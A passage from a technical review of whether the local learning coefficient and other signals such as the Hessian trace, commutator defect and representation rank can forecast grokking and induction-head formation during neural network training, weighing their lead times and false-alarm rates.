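An alarm based on the peak could easily sound when the jump in test accuracy is well under way, even though the peak comes before the jump. A monitor can't recognise a peak until the curve has come down from it, and in these experiments the curve comes down while test accuracy is rising.

Averaging across seeds can also create a lead time that no single run has. Suppose the LLC stays at 100 in every run until the network groks and then immediately drops to 50, so the true lead time is zero. If the runs grok at times spread evenly between epochs 10,000 and 20,000, the average LLC starts to fall at epoch 10,000, but average test accuracy doesn't reach the midpoint of its rise until epoch 15,000. Someone comparing the two averages might report a lead time of 5,000 epochs.

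Measuring the interval separately in each run would rule this out, but Cullen and colleagues don't report lead times for individual runs or propose an alarm rule. Their baseline set-up saves a checkpoint every 100 epochs, which would be frequent enough for a plateau like the one of about 1,500 epochs in the 575-lab run.

They do relate the LLC to the length of the delay across different learning rates. They measure grokking severity as the gap between training and test accuracy, averaged over the whole run. Networks trained with higher learning rates had lower severity and a lower LLC peak. They suggest that larger steps keep the network out of sharp regions, so it spends less time memorising.

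A simpler explanation for much of the effect on severity is that larger steps take a network through the same changes in fewer epochs. The developer also chooses the learning rate, so they could use its link with delay without measuring the LLC. The 100 seeds could be used for a more informative test of whether, among runs with identical settings, those with a higher peak take longer to generalise.

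In an early version of the paper, from March 2026, Cullen and colleagues write that the LLC curve closely mirrors the validation loss, which is the loss on the unseen part of the table. For modular addition, then, a developer could get much the same curve by running the network on some unseen sums, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to estimate the LLC.

### The Hessian trace as a cheaper rival

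Cullen and colleagues made a comparison with the trace of the Hessian, another measure that needs no held-out data. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. They estimated the trace with Hutchinson's method, which multiplies the Hessian by random vectors and averages the results, without constructing the full matrix.

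The Hessian trace, an ordinary measure of curvature, also peaks before the transition. It diverges from the LLC only afterwards, when a warning would be too late. On this evidence, the LLC provides no earlier warning of grokking than the Hessian trace does.

The trace also takes about a tenth of the computation of an LLC estimate, if the batches are the same size. Cullen and colleagues used 100 random vectors for the trace, and the product for each vector takes about as much computation as two gradients. An LLC estimate with their settings takes 2,100 sampler steps, each with its own gradient.

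The LLC estimate and the Hessian trace may agree before the transition partly because of the sampler. The estimator undercounts flat directions, and with the paper's settings a bowl-shaped direction whose curvature a is well below 0.17 adds only about 3a to the estimate. If most directions are that flat, the LLC estimate is roughly three times the Hessian trace, or somewhat less because the chains are short, so the two curves would have to change direction together. They can diverge when sharper directions contribute more, because each direction adds at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate but can add any amount to the trace.

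Away from a minimum, the trace can be misleading because upward and downward curvature can cancel. Cullen and colleagues point out that the surface x² − y² has a trace of zero although it is far from flat. The trace also depends on the units of the parameters, unlike the true LLC. These are good reasons to prefer the LLC as a definition of complexity, but it has not yet given better warning of grokking than the trace. Comparisons could also include the total size of the weights, which takes little compute to measure and which earlier work by Liu and others linked to grokking.

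### Runs that never grok

Measuring a false-alarm rate requires networks that memorise their training data and never generalise. Cullen and colleagues had a way to produce such networks. In the March version, they trained networks on different fractions of the table and estimated that grokking requires about 2.5 to 3 times p log p examples. For p = 53, that is roughly 530 to 630 of the 2,809 entries. Two of the fractions they tried, 10 and 15 per cent (about 280 and 420 entries), are below this estimated threshold.

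They do not show LLC curves for quadratic networks that failed to generalise, so it is unclear whether the LLC also peaks and falls in those runs. It might if weight decay keeps simplifying a memorising solution that never becomes correct on unseen sums. The March version includes one transformer that did not grok, and its LLC curve again correlated with its test error, but one run with a different architecture is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

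The severity measure doesn't help here either, because it gives a score of zero to any run that ends below 95 per cent test accuracy. A network that never generalises therefore gets the same score as one that generalises immediately. Lakkapragada's rate test also left out the networks that did not grok.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a simpler model in which one can calculate beforehand which runs will generalise. Each example contains one faint but always reliable clue to the correct label, along with many random numbers. The model can fit the training labels quickly by using chance patterns in the random numbers. Its reliance on the clue starts small, grows exponentially and then levels off, so test accuracy improves much later than training accuracy.

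Different causes can produce the same delay in this model. Without weight decay, halving the strength of the clue doubles the time the model takes to reach half its final reliance on the clue. Reducing the initial reliance from a thousandth to a millionth of its final value also doubles this time. An observer could not tell from the plateau's length which had happened, and a monitor calibrated on one kind of delay might fail on the other.

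Weight decay can prevent generalisation. In one experiment with 400 examples, 360 random inputs and a weak clue, Gning and Dohmatob found that the model grokked with little or no weight decay but never reached 95 per cent test accuracy with weight decay of 0.001. They did not measure the LLC. Estimating it in matched runs with weight decay above and below the level that prevents grokking would take little compute, and would show whether the LLC's peak distinguishes a network that is about to generalise from one that never will.

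## Transformers followed through training

In the grokking experiments, each network had one task to learn and the researchers knew which jump to expect. A language model picks up many abilities in one run, so it is a better test of whether the LLC can reveal changes that nobody specified beforehand. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. They divided each run into developmental stages using only the shape of the LLC curve, then searched each stage for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure. Barez and colleagues call the match between the stages and these changes the central empirical result of developmental interpretability.

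### Dividing a run into stages

One of the two models is a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on text for 50,000 steps. It has two layers with eight attention heads each, an architecture in which Olsson and colleagues had already studied induction heads.

The other model has about 50,000 parameters and learns regression. Each input is a series of examples in which a value y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus noise. The weights differ from series to series, so the model has to infer them from the examples. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input without any change to its parameters.

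Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levels off. They fit a smooth curve to the noisy estimates, calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and mark a boundary where the slope crosses zero or comes close to zero without changing sign. The rule comes from the Bayesian theory, in which a plateau corresponds to the posterior staying in one basin and the stretch between plateaus corresponds to its move into another.

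The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of the logarithm and the tolerance for "almost zero". Once the researchers have fixed these choices, a program can find the boundaries automatically. They gave the sampler the same sequence of batches and random noise at every checkpoint to reduce chance differences between checkpoints. Computing the language model's curve took around 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

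### The language model's stages

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Main change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | learns common phrases and uses token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads develop |
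| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | none found |

The model first learns the frequencies of pairs of tokens, and its predictions match these frequencies most closely at about step 900. After that, it begins to use more of the preceding text, and its predictions of common three- and four-token sequences improve greatly. It also starts to rely on information about each token's position in the text. Removing that information has almost no effect on the loss before step 900 but raises it afterwards.

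The induction mechanism develops over the next two stages. From step 6,500, two heads in the first layer increasingly attend to the previous token. From step 8,500, two heads in the second layer become induction heads, and the model gets better at using earlier text.

This is good evidence that the LLC curve reflects real changes in the model. The scores for previous-token heads, induction heads and in-context learning follow earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, so the researchers did not invent them to fit the curve. The first four stages also appeared in the LLC curves for all five training seeds.

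Hoogland and colleagues started from the stage boundaries and looked for changes that matched them. This method can show that most stages contain something interesting, but not how many important changes the LLC misses. Their comparison across seeds covers only the loss and LLC curves, so it does not show whether the boundaries shift together with the induction heads.

The researchers found no change to match the last stage, which takes up two-thirds of the run. They may not have measured the right thing, or the LLC may have drifted without any change worth knowing about. The stage split in two in three of the five seeds, but they draw no conclusion from that because estimates late in training are noisy. A developer who investigated every stage boundary would have spent time on these without knowing whether there was anything to find.

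### Why this is marking in hindsight

The researchers smoothed the whole curve after training had finished, so where each boundary fell depended partly on later checkpoints. For the regression model, they also tuned the sampler on the final checkpoint before checking the settings on some earlier ones. They therefore identified the boundaries in hindsight, and nobody has shown how soon a monitor could have found them during training.

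Even an ideal monitor might detect these changes late, because a plateau often comes when a change is ending. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) interpret such plateaus as points where some structure or behaviour has finished developing. The language model's first boundary fits this interpretation, since it falls where the model's predictions most closely match token-pair frequencies. A developer who waited for that plateau would learn about the ability after the model had acquired it.

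The timing also depends on the sampler's settings. Wang and colleagues studied the same language model but raised nβ from 23 to 30. On some types of text, the fall in the LLC ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of from 6,500 to 8,500. On others, it flattened out. They think the new settings are a more likely cause than the choice of text. A lead time of 1,000 steps could therefore come entirely from the estimator's settings.

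### The regression model and the Hessian

The regression model first learns to ignore the examples and predict zero, which is the best guess without them. Its LLC estimate rises by 21.4 over these 1,000 steps. The model then learns to use the examples, and the estimate rises by another 149 up to step 40,000. This second stage is much longer than the jump. In-context learning emerges in the first half of this stage, and the improvement from later examples in a series stabilises at about step 23,000, 17,000 steps before the next plateau.

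The LLC estimate then falls by 12.3 up to step 126,000 and by another 44.1 up to step 320,000. During these stages, the model gets slightly better on typical inputs but worse on series with unusually large values of x. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the model's internal values before the output, shrink to zero, so other parameters have little or no effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. In the final stage, up to step 500,000, the estimate rises by 3.56, and they again found no matching change.

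The LLC curve also did not reveal one change in the model's behaviour. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the model's predictions for unusually large or small inputs shrank rapidly towards zero. By about step 23,000, the model had recovered on the moderately unusual ones. The boundary rule marked no boundary at the turning point, around step 4,000.

Hessian statistics did worse than the LLC at finding the stages of the regression model. The trace and the largest eigenvalue (the largest curvature in any direction) revealed only one of the four boundaries. This comparison favours the LLC, because the boundaries were defined using the LLC curve. It shows that the measures behave differently, but not that the LLC is better at finding new abilities. Two of the boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are also clearly visible in the loss.

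Wang and colleagues found that the Hessian trace revealed the language model's boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500, but not the one at 6,500. The boundary at 8,500 matters most for monitoring because induction heads begin to develop there. The trace took about as much computation as the LLC and was easier to tune. But its curves for individual heads were less stable, and Wang and colleagues preferred the LLC because it gave a clearer overall picture.

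### Did the LLC register the early wiring?

The heads that later form the induction mechanism begin to work together between steps 900 and 6,500. A second-layer head starts to read from the part of the model's internal state that a first-layer head writes to. Researchers call this composition and can measure it from the weights alone. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the mechanism are in place before outputs or attention patterns measurably change. Ideally, a safety monitor would detect this kind of early internal change.

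The LLC estimate rose by 22.5 during this stage, but composition may not have caused the rise. The model was also learning common phrases and token positions, which might have produced the whole increase. To separate the effects, one could estimate the LLC in a matched run whose heads never compose.

The fall that began at step 6,500 looks more promising as a warning because it came 2,000 steps before the induction heads began to develop. But it was a drop of only 1.57 after a rise of 48.9. Some of the runs that Wang and colleagues trained with other seeds had no such fall, although every run developed at least one induction head, so an alarm based on the fall would have missed the jumps in those runs.

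The LLC estimate also fell in a model that could not develop induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, and the induction mechanism requires two layers. The model's LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, just before a bump in the loss, much as the two-layer model's did before its own bump. They did not investigate the cause closely. One model is not enough to establish a false-alarm rate, but this result is a good reason not to treat a falling LLC as a sign of induction heads.

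Composition scores may be a better early sign of this particular jump, but unlike the LLC, they are useful only to someone who already understands the mechanism.

### One head and one kind of text at a time

A small mechanism may barely affect the LLC of a whole model. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up between plateaus. Wang and colleagues introduced the refined LLC, which can be measured for one component, such as an attention head, with all other parameters frozen. It can also be calculated from the loss on a chosen kind of data. The volume law stays the same, but V(ε) now includes only settings of that component whose loss on that data is close to the current value.

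Wang and colleagues tracked the LLC of each of the language model's 16 heads. The curves started out similar and then separated, and heads that ended up with similar functions had similar curves. In the second layer, the LLC was higher for heads that memorised more phrases than for induction heads, which follow a simple rule. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a mechanism.

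The two induction heads had almost identical refined LLCs on ordinary text at the end of training, but one head had a clearly higher refined LLC on code. The researchers disabled each head in turn and found that this head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The LLC curves for code also showed that the two heads had formed several thousand steps apart.

The method also led to the discovery of the new circuit that Barez and colleagues mention in their survey. Wang and colleagues suspected that second-layer heads take over some complex phrases once the two layers begin to work together. They used the predictions of a one-layer transformer as the data, so that the refined LLC would measure what each head had learned about simple phrases. This value fell unexpectedly for several first-layer heads. Further tests suggested that these heads were forgetting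 some simple phrases and starting to support heads in the second layer. Together, the two layers could match nested brackets. The refined LLC had helped the researchers decide which heads to examine and when in training to examine them, which was the more modest aim of the original programme.

None of this was live detection. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing their whole development, and they chose the number of groups by eye. When they measured both induction heads together on code, the curve peaked as the improvement in in-context learning was ending, too late to serve as a warning. A simpler method, which replaces a head's output with its output on another text and records the rise in loss, put the heads in nearly the same final order. Such tests generally take less computation.

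Code was informative because it is full of repeated names and syntax, which induction heads are good at predicting. For scientific abstracts, stories and other human languages, the whole-model curves were mostly shifted copies of the original. A developer worried about an unknown ability would have to guess which data might reveal it, which is part of the problem the LLC was supposed to avoid.

Measuring more components also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of 16 heads had an independent 1 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm during a run, the chance of at least one would be about 15 per cent. It would be higher in a large model, which has far more heads.

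### Intervening on the training data

Hoogland and colleagues said in the preprint title of their two-transformer study that degeneracy "drives" development. They replaced "drives" with "and" in the published title, and they call the evidence suggestive in the abstract. They say that future work should try to establish a causal connection between changes in degeneracy and changes in the model.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained the 3-million-parameter language model while giving the tokens most closely linked to induction 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight in the loss, with four seeds for each setting. Giving these tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them more than their normal weight made the heads form earlier and become stronger.

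This shows that the induction patterns in the data drive the formation of the heads, but not that a change in the LLC causes it. The 16 runs would still be useful for testing a monitor, because the jump comes at different times in some and is nearly absent in others. If the LLC tracks induction heads, its rise in the fourth stage should shift in time with them and largely disappear when they fail to form.

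A second experiment came closer to testing the LLC itself. Small transformers had to decide whether sequences of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as ")(", which contain equal numbers of each parenthesis in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. Before the intervention, average accuracy on the omitted sequences was 0.31, because most models had learned to compare the numbers.

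Wang and Murfet then added sequences that both rules classify in the same way. One set raised the LLC of the nesting solutions but hardly changed that of the counting solutions. All 100 models trained on this mixture learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted sequences fell to 0.004. They designed the other set to raise the LLC of the counting solutions, but it lowered the LLC of all the models they measured, especially those that checked the nesting. More models then learned to check the nesting, and average accuracy rose to 0.50.

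Both results fit the theory's prediction that training favours the solution with the lower LLC, although the second intervention didn't work as planned. They are not a clean test of causation, because new training examples alter the gradients from the first step and could steer a model towards one rule for reasons unrelated to the LLC. The experiment also examines only which solution training finds, so it gives no information about when a jump will happen.

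### A general solution that fades

Some abilities appear during training and then disappear. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case of this with a regression problem like the one above. They drew the hidden weights from a fixed list of M possibilities, called tasks. A model can solve the problem either by memorising the list and working out which tasks best fit the examples, or by using ridge regression, which estimates the weights directly and also works for tasks outside the list.

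The outcome depended on how many tasks were on the list. With very few, the model went straight to memorising. With 362 or more, it settled on the general method and stayed there. With 16 to 128, it first approached the general method and then switched to memorising. Its loss on new tasks fell and later rose, so testing only the finished model would not have shown that it had once handled new tasks better.

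Carroll and colleagues explain the switch with the free energy formula. Memorising the training tasks gives a lower loss on them, but storing a long list of tasks takes more information. The general method is simpler, so it has lower free energy at first, but memorising has lower free energy later. The longer the list, the more complexity memorising adds and the less it improves the loss, so the switch happens later.

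Their LLC estimates partly support this explanation. In models that ended up memorising, the LLC rose with the length of the list and passed the general method's value at around the length where the detour began to appear. But it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. The theory also implies that models should eventually switch to memorising for any finite list, but with long lists they never switched during training. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a reason. They compared the LLCs of finished models trained on different lists, so the results do not show whether the LLC changes before, during or after the switch in a single run.

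### Whether a jump shows as a rise or a fall

A jump can coincide with either a rise or a fall in the LLC. The table lists results from the toy models, the grokking experiments and the transformers.

| Setting | Change in the model | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon autoencoder | reconstructs its inputs more accurately | rises |
| Mouse in a gridworld | learns to find the cheese | rises |
| Modular addition | generalises to unseen sums | falls |
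| Language model, steps 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads develop | falls slightly in most runs |
| Language model, steps 8,500–17,000 | induction heads develop | rises |
| Regression model, steps 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples | rises |
| Regression model, steps 40,000–320,000 | becomes less robust to large inputs | falls |

These results are compatible because the LLC measures complexity, not ability. If a model adds a mechanism, more parameters matter and the LLC should rise. If it replaces many memorised answers with one rule, or stops using some of its parameters, the LLC should fall. In the fading solution, which is roughly the reverse of grokking, the model replaces a general method with a memorised list. If the list is long enough, this loss of general ability should in theory come with a higher LLC.

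The change in loss gives some indication of whether the LLC estimate will rise or fall. In the six stages of the two transformers where the loss fell by more than 0.3, the estimate always rose. In the other four stages, it fell three times and rose once. The two models use different loss scales, so the 0.3 threshold has no general meaning. But the pattern fits the free energy formula, which favors a more complex solution only if its loss is low enough to offset the added complexity. A grokking network has little training loss left to reduce, so the formula gives less reason to expect its LLC to rise.

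Complexity can also rise in some parts of a model while it falls in others. In every run that Wang and colleagues examined, the refined LLCs of the phrase-memorising heads began to fall after the second stage, even when the LLC of the whole model did not. In those cases, other parts of the model must have offset the fall. The whole-model LLC can therefore stay almost constant while the model reorganises, which may help to explain why the third stage is so faint and unreliable.

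An alarm rule therefore has to respond to both rises and falls. If the noise follows a normal distribution, watching both directions doubles the false-alarm rate at a given threshold. To keep the rate at 5 per cent per check, a developer would have to raise the threshold from about 1.64 to 1.96 standard deviations. This makes small jumps somewhat harder to detect, but the loss of sensitivity is manageable.

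Deciding what counts as unusual movement is harder. The language model's LLC estimate rose for the first 6,500 steps, so an alarm that responded to any rise would have sounded almost continuously. The developer would have to look for changes in the slope instead, which is more sensitive to noise than the level. Fitting the slope to more checkpoints makes the slope estimate steadier but delays the alarm.

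The direction of the change could still guide the investigation after an alarm. After a rise, it makes sense to look for a new mechanism, or for memorisation that has displaced a more general method. After a fall, it makes sense to test whether the model has generalised and whether it has lost abilities on unusual inputs, as the regression model did.

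## Forecasts with measured lead times and false alarms

Nobody has yet published an alarm rule for the LLC with a measured lead time and false-alarm rate. Researchers have measured one or both for several other signals, mostly in small networks that grok or develop induction heads. An LLC monitor would have to do at least as well as these alarms, some of which give less warning than their lead times suggest.

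### Swapping two gradient steps

On a perfectly even slope, a gradient step on one batch of data followed by a step on another leads to the same place as the two steps in reverse order. Where the landscape curves, the first step changes the gradient for the second, so the order matters. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses the size of this difference, the commutator defect, as a warning of grokking. Let θ_AB be the parameters after a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and θ_BA the parameters after the reverse order. If g_A and g_B are the two gradients and η is the step size, the defect is

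D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖).

The alarm goes off when the median of five measurements is above 20 and also more than ten times its value at the start of training. Each measurement takes four gradient computations, so checking every 100 steps adds about 20 per cent to the compute used for training, and checking every 500 steps adds about 4 per cent.

Xu tested the alarm on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings of parentheses reads a string and outputs how deeply nested each parenthesis is. The alarm preceded the jump in 11 of the 12 SCAN networks that grokked, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and never sounded in the other. In the 15 Dyck networks that grokked, the lead ranged from 200 to 65,000 steps.

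Xu finds that the lead grows slightly faster than the grokking time t. For SCAN, the lead is about 0.149 t^1.18, with an R² of 0.990, and Xu concludes that the warning improves as training slows down. But the lead is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so it almost equals the grokking time whenever the alarm comes early. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 in each of the 11 SCAN runs would also give leads that follow a power law, with an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. We can therefore infer from the close fit that Xu's alarm comes early, but not that it contains any information about when the network will grok.

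Runs that differ only in their seed are a better test, and in these the alarm predicted the timing of grokking poorly. It went off at step 200 in all three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the network with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) was the last to grok, at step 44,000, and the one with the latest alarm (step 13,500) was the first, at step 29,000.

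The lead also depends heavily on the definition of grokking. For the results above, test accuracy had to stay at 98 per cent or more for three evaluations in a row. When Xu instead dated grokking by the first time accuracy reached 95 per cent, the average lead in the three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001 fell from about 4,700 steps to 800.

Xu reports no false positives in six control runs, but this figure counts the controls that grokked, not those that set off the alarm. An earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), provides better evidence. Xu trained a transformer with 290,000 parameters on six operations modulo 97. Networks grokked on four of the operations, and the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking (1,117 on average). They never grokked on the other two, yet the defect still rose to 30 to 50 times its early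 value. It rose at least 500-fold in the networks that grokked, but the two groups looked alike early on, when a warning would have been useful. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The SCAN network that grokked without an alarm suggests that the rise isn't strictly necessary either, at least as the rule measures it.

The defect may also rise because gradients shrink once a network has memorised its training data. For small steps, the defect is roughly the curvature divided by the size of the gradients. In a model with a single parameter w and two batches whose losses are parabolas with the same curvature and minima at 0 and 1, the defect is 1/(|w| |w − 1|), whatever the curvature. It rises 55-fold as w moves from 11 to 2, although the curvature is constant. An alarm that responded to memorisation would precede grokking in every run, but would also give false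 alarms in networks that memorise and never grok. Plotting the size of the gradients next to the defect would show how much of its rise comes from shrinking gradients.

Another signal in the earlier paper performed better. Xu arranges ten recent parameter updates in a matrix and tracks the gap between its second and third largest squared singular values, which measure how strongly the updates share a few directions. The gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs, and it shrank in only 1 of 12 controls. But the controls had no weight decay, so weight decay itself may cause the shrinkage. Xu also measured the shrinkage up to the moment of grokking, which someone monitoring training would not know in advance.

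### Reading outputs and representations

Shreel Golwala's *ILDR* measures how well a network separates classes of inputs internally. If the task is multiplication modulo 97, all pairs of numbers with the same answer form a class. ILDR is the average squared distance between class centres, divided by the average squared distance of inputs from the centre of their own class. Golwala calculates it from the network's internal values just before the output layer and records an alarm when it reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

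Unlike the commutator defect, this alarm distinguishes between seeds. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, it preceded grokking by 950 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 250. Networks with earlier alarms mostly grokked earlier too. The published times give a rank correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean that the networks grokked in exactly the order of their alarms. An alarm based on the total size of the weights sounded an average of 450 steps after grokking.

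But the alarm may be detecting the start of the jump. In another experiment with five seeds, Golwala found that test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was already between 31 and 37 per cent in three runs and 99 per cent in a fourth, whereas guessing would give about 1 per cent. The measure requires labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and anyone who has those can also measure test accuracy. An alarm that sounded when test accuracy reached 10 per cent might have come about as early, but Golwala does not make this comparison.

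The lead disappears as the network gets more training data. It was 3,400 steps with 20 per cent of the table and 500 steps with 30 per cent, but with 40 per cent the alarm came 500 steps late. Golwala attributes this to the representations and the accuracy improving almost simultaneously when there is more data. The late alarm is also partly due to the rule, which takes its baseline at step 3,000, by which point the 40 per cent network had already grokked.

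Golwala did not train networks that could never grok, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The alarm also does not guarantee a jump if training changes afterwards. In one experiment, Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value as soon as the alarm sounded, and two of the three networks did not grok within 20,000 steps.

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) test an alarm for grokking that uses only training examples. They record the log-probability that a small transformer gives to the correct answer on 100 fixed examples, and summarise how these values are distributed at each step. For each short stretch of training, they fit a linear rule to how the distribution changes. The rule's error, called the residual, is larger when the outputs change less regularly. They tested several alarm thresholds on 5 runs that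 grokked and 12 that did not, leaving out runs that generalised early.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times its baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times its baseline in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times its baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle rule, chosen beforehand, raised 10 alarms, of which only 4 were correct. That 40 per cent is not much higher than the 29 per cent of all runs that grokked (5 of 17). The median lead time is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule rarely raised an alarm and missed every run that grokked.

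These results look worse than Golwala's or Xu's partly because Wang, Ying and Kanamori measured false alarms and the others did not. Without the false alarm figures, a lead of 1,068 steps would have looked impressive. The researchers present the residual as a way to locate the transition in the settings they studied, and explicitly decline to call it a universal early warning.

### Representation rank in larger models

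*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* tests representation rank as a warning signal in much larger models. This rank is roughly the number of dimensions over which a model spreads its internal values for a task. Jayadev Billa trained transformers of six sizes, up to 151 million parameters, on eight simple tasks. The rank collapsed within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the collapse came before the model learned the task, at every size and with all three seeds. Larger models learned the easy tasks during the collapse, which left no time for a warning.

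Billa then examined Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the largest one, the rank for a logical deduction task was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then reached 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000. Billa puts the lead at about 49,000 steps. On seven easier benchmarks, the rank gave no lead.

The perfect record on hard tasks is less informative than it looks, because the collapse happens early on every task and so necessarily precedes anything the model learns later. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the rank for the deduction task collapsed and recovered on the same schedule, but accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and later fell to 4 per cent, which is close to a false alarm. The lowest rank also did not predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first, and Billa acknowledges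 that the rank does not show when one ability will arrive relative to another.

Billa also estimated the LLC in the smallest model, which has 405,000 parameters. The estimate peaked at about step 400 and then declined continuously, with no distinct event to use as an alarm. This is weak evidence against the LLC because Billa set the localisation strength γ to 10,000, a thousand times the upper end of the range that Lau and colleagues suggest. Such a strong pull towards the checkpoint may have hidden changes that a better-tuned sampler would have detected.

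### What the training settings already predict

For induction heads, a developer can make a forecast before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different batch sizes B and context sizes C, where C is the number of tokens in each text. Induction heads begin to form after approximately

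U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates of the parameters. With batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates. With 512 texts per batch it gives about 780, although the model then reads almost nine times as many tokens before the jump. The number of parameters made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

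Because the times vary so much, the formula's predictions can still be substantially wrong despite this high correlation. For the Pythia models, which trained on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens at each step, the formula predicts that induction heads begin to form at about 0.8 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* examined five series of Pythia checkpoints and found almost no sign of induction at 1.07 billion tokens, but a strong effect by 2.1 billion.

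The training data can also be used to predict that a jump will never happen. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it. Induction heads did not form below a fairly sharp boundary that depends on both properties. Someone who knew these statistics could rule out many false alarms without looking inside the model.

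Aoyama and colleagues also reran six combinations of batch and context size with two more seeds. The timing varied little between seeds, so a monitor could improve only slightly on the formula's predictions.

### Forecasting each seed separately

Gunner Levi Howe tried to predict that remainder in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on a synthetic language in which each token depends on the one before it and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. Howe dated each model's jump by its behaviour, as the point where repetition lowered its loss by at least 2 nats in two evaluations in a row. A gain of 2 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 7.4. The jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

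Howe's alarm is based on the previous-token head, which develops before the induction head that relies on it. The alarm triggers when a score for attention to the previous token reaches 0.10 in the first layer. The alarms preceded the jumps by a median of 975 steps and came in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

An alarm based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the best loss threshold in hindsight. The order of the alarms is poor evidence that they predict jumps, because an alarm that sounds during every jump also ranks the runs correctly. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake. The small early improvement in copying before the jump had almost no correlation with the jump's timing (−0.03).

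Howe used 15 of the runs to calibrate a forecast with an interval 300 steps wide, which contained the jump in all of the other 15. Someone who knew only the range of jump times across the 30 seeds would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps. The forecast improves on a formula that gives every seed the same prediction, and it is the strongest evidence so far that anyone can predict a jump in a particular run.

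Howe then publicly registered the rule before training new models. In a blind test with wider models and less repetition in the text, all 10 jumps fell within the predicted interval. In another, with a newly generated language, 9 of 10 did. These results are about what one would expect from intervals with a stated coverage of 90 per cent.

Further experiments showed that these tests had been fairly easy for the rule to pass. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and jump 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so forecasts based on a fixed lead of 975 steps would have failed. The ratio between the alarm step and the jump step was more stable, and across 80 runs the alarm typically came 84 per cent of the way to the jump. For a third blind test, Howe predicted that the jump would come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it did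 in all 5 runs at a new learning rate.

The ratio rule applies more widely but is much less precise. If the alarm sounds at step 5,400, the rule predicts a jump between steps 5,994 and 7,344. This 1,350-step interval is almost as wide as the whole range for the original 30 seeds, so the 5 successes are weaker evidence of seed-by-seed forecasting than the 19 out of 20 in the earlier tests. A narrower interval would probably have worked, since the observed ratios were between 1.16 and 1.23.

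Howe found that previous-token heads also came before induction in public models, namely the five Pythia series and two generations of OLMo, another family of open language models. The second OLMo generation had the previous-token head after 1 billion tokens, when it still showed no ability to copy. But these families have only one run for each configuration, and all five Pythia series jumped between the same two checkpoints. The data can therefore be used to confirm the order of events, but not to test whether the alarm predicts differences between seeds.

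### Networks built to cause false alarms

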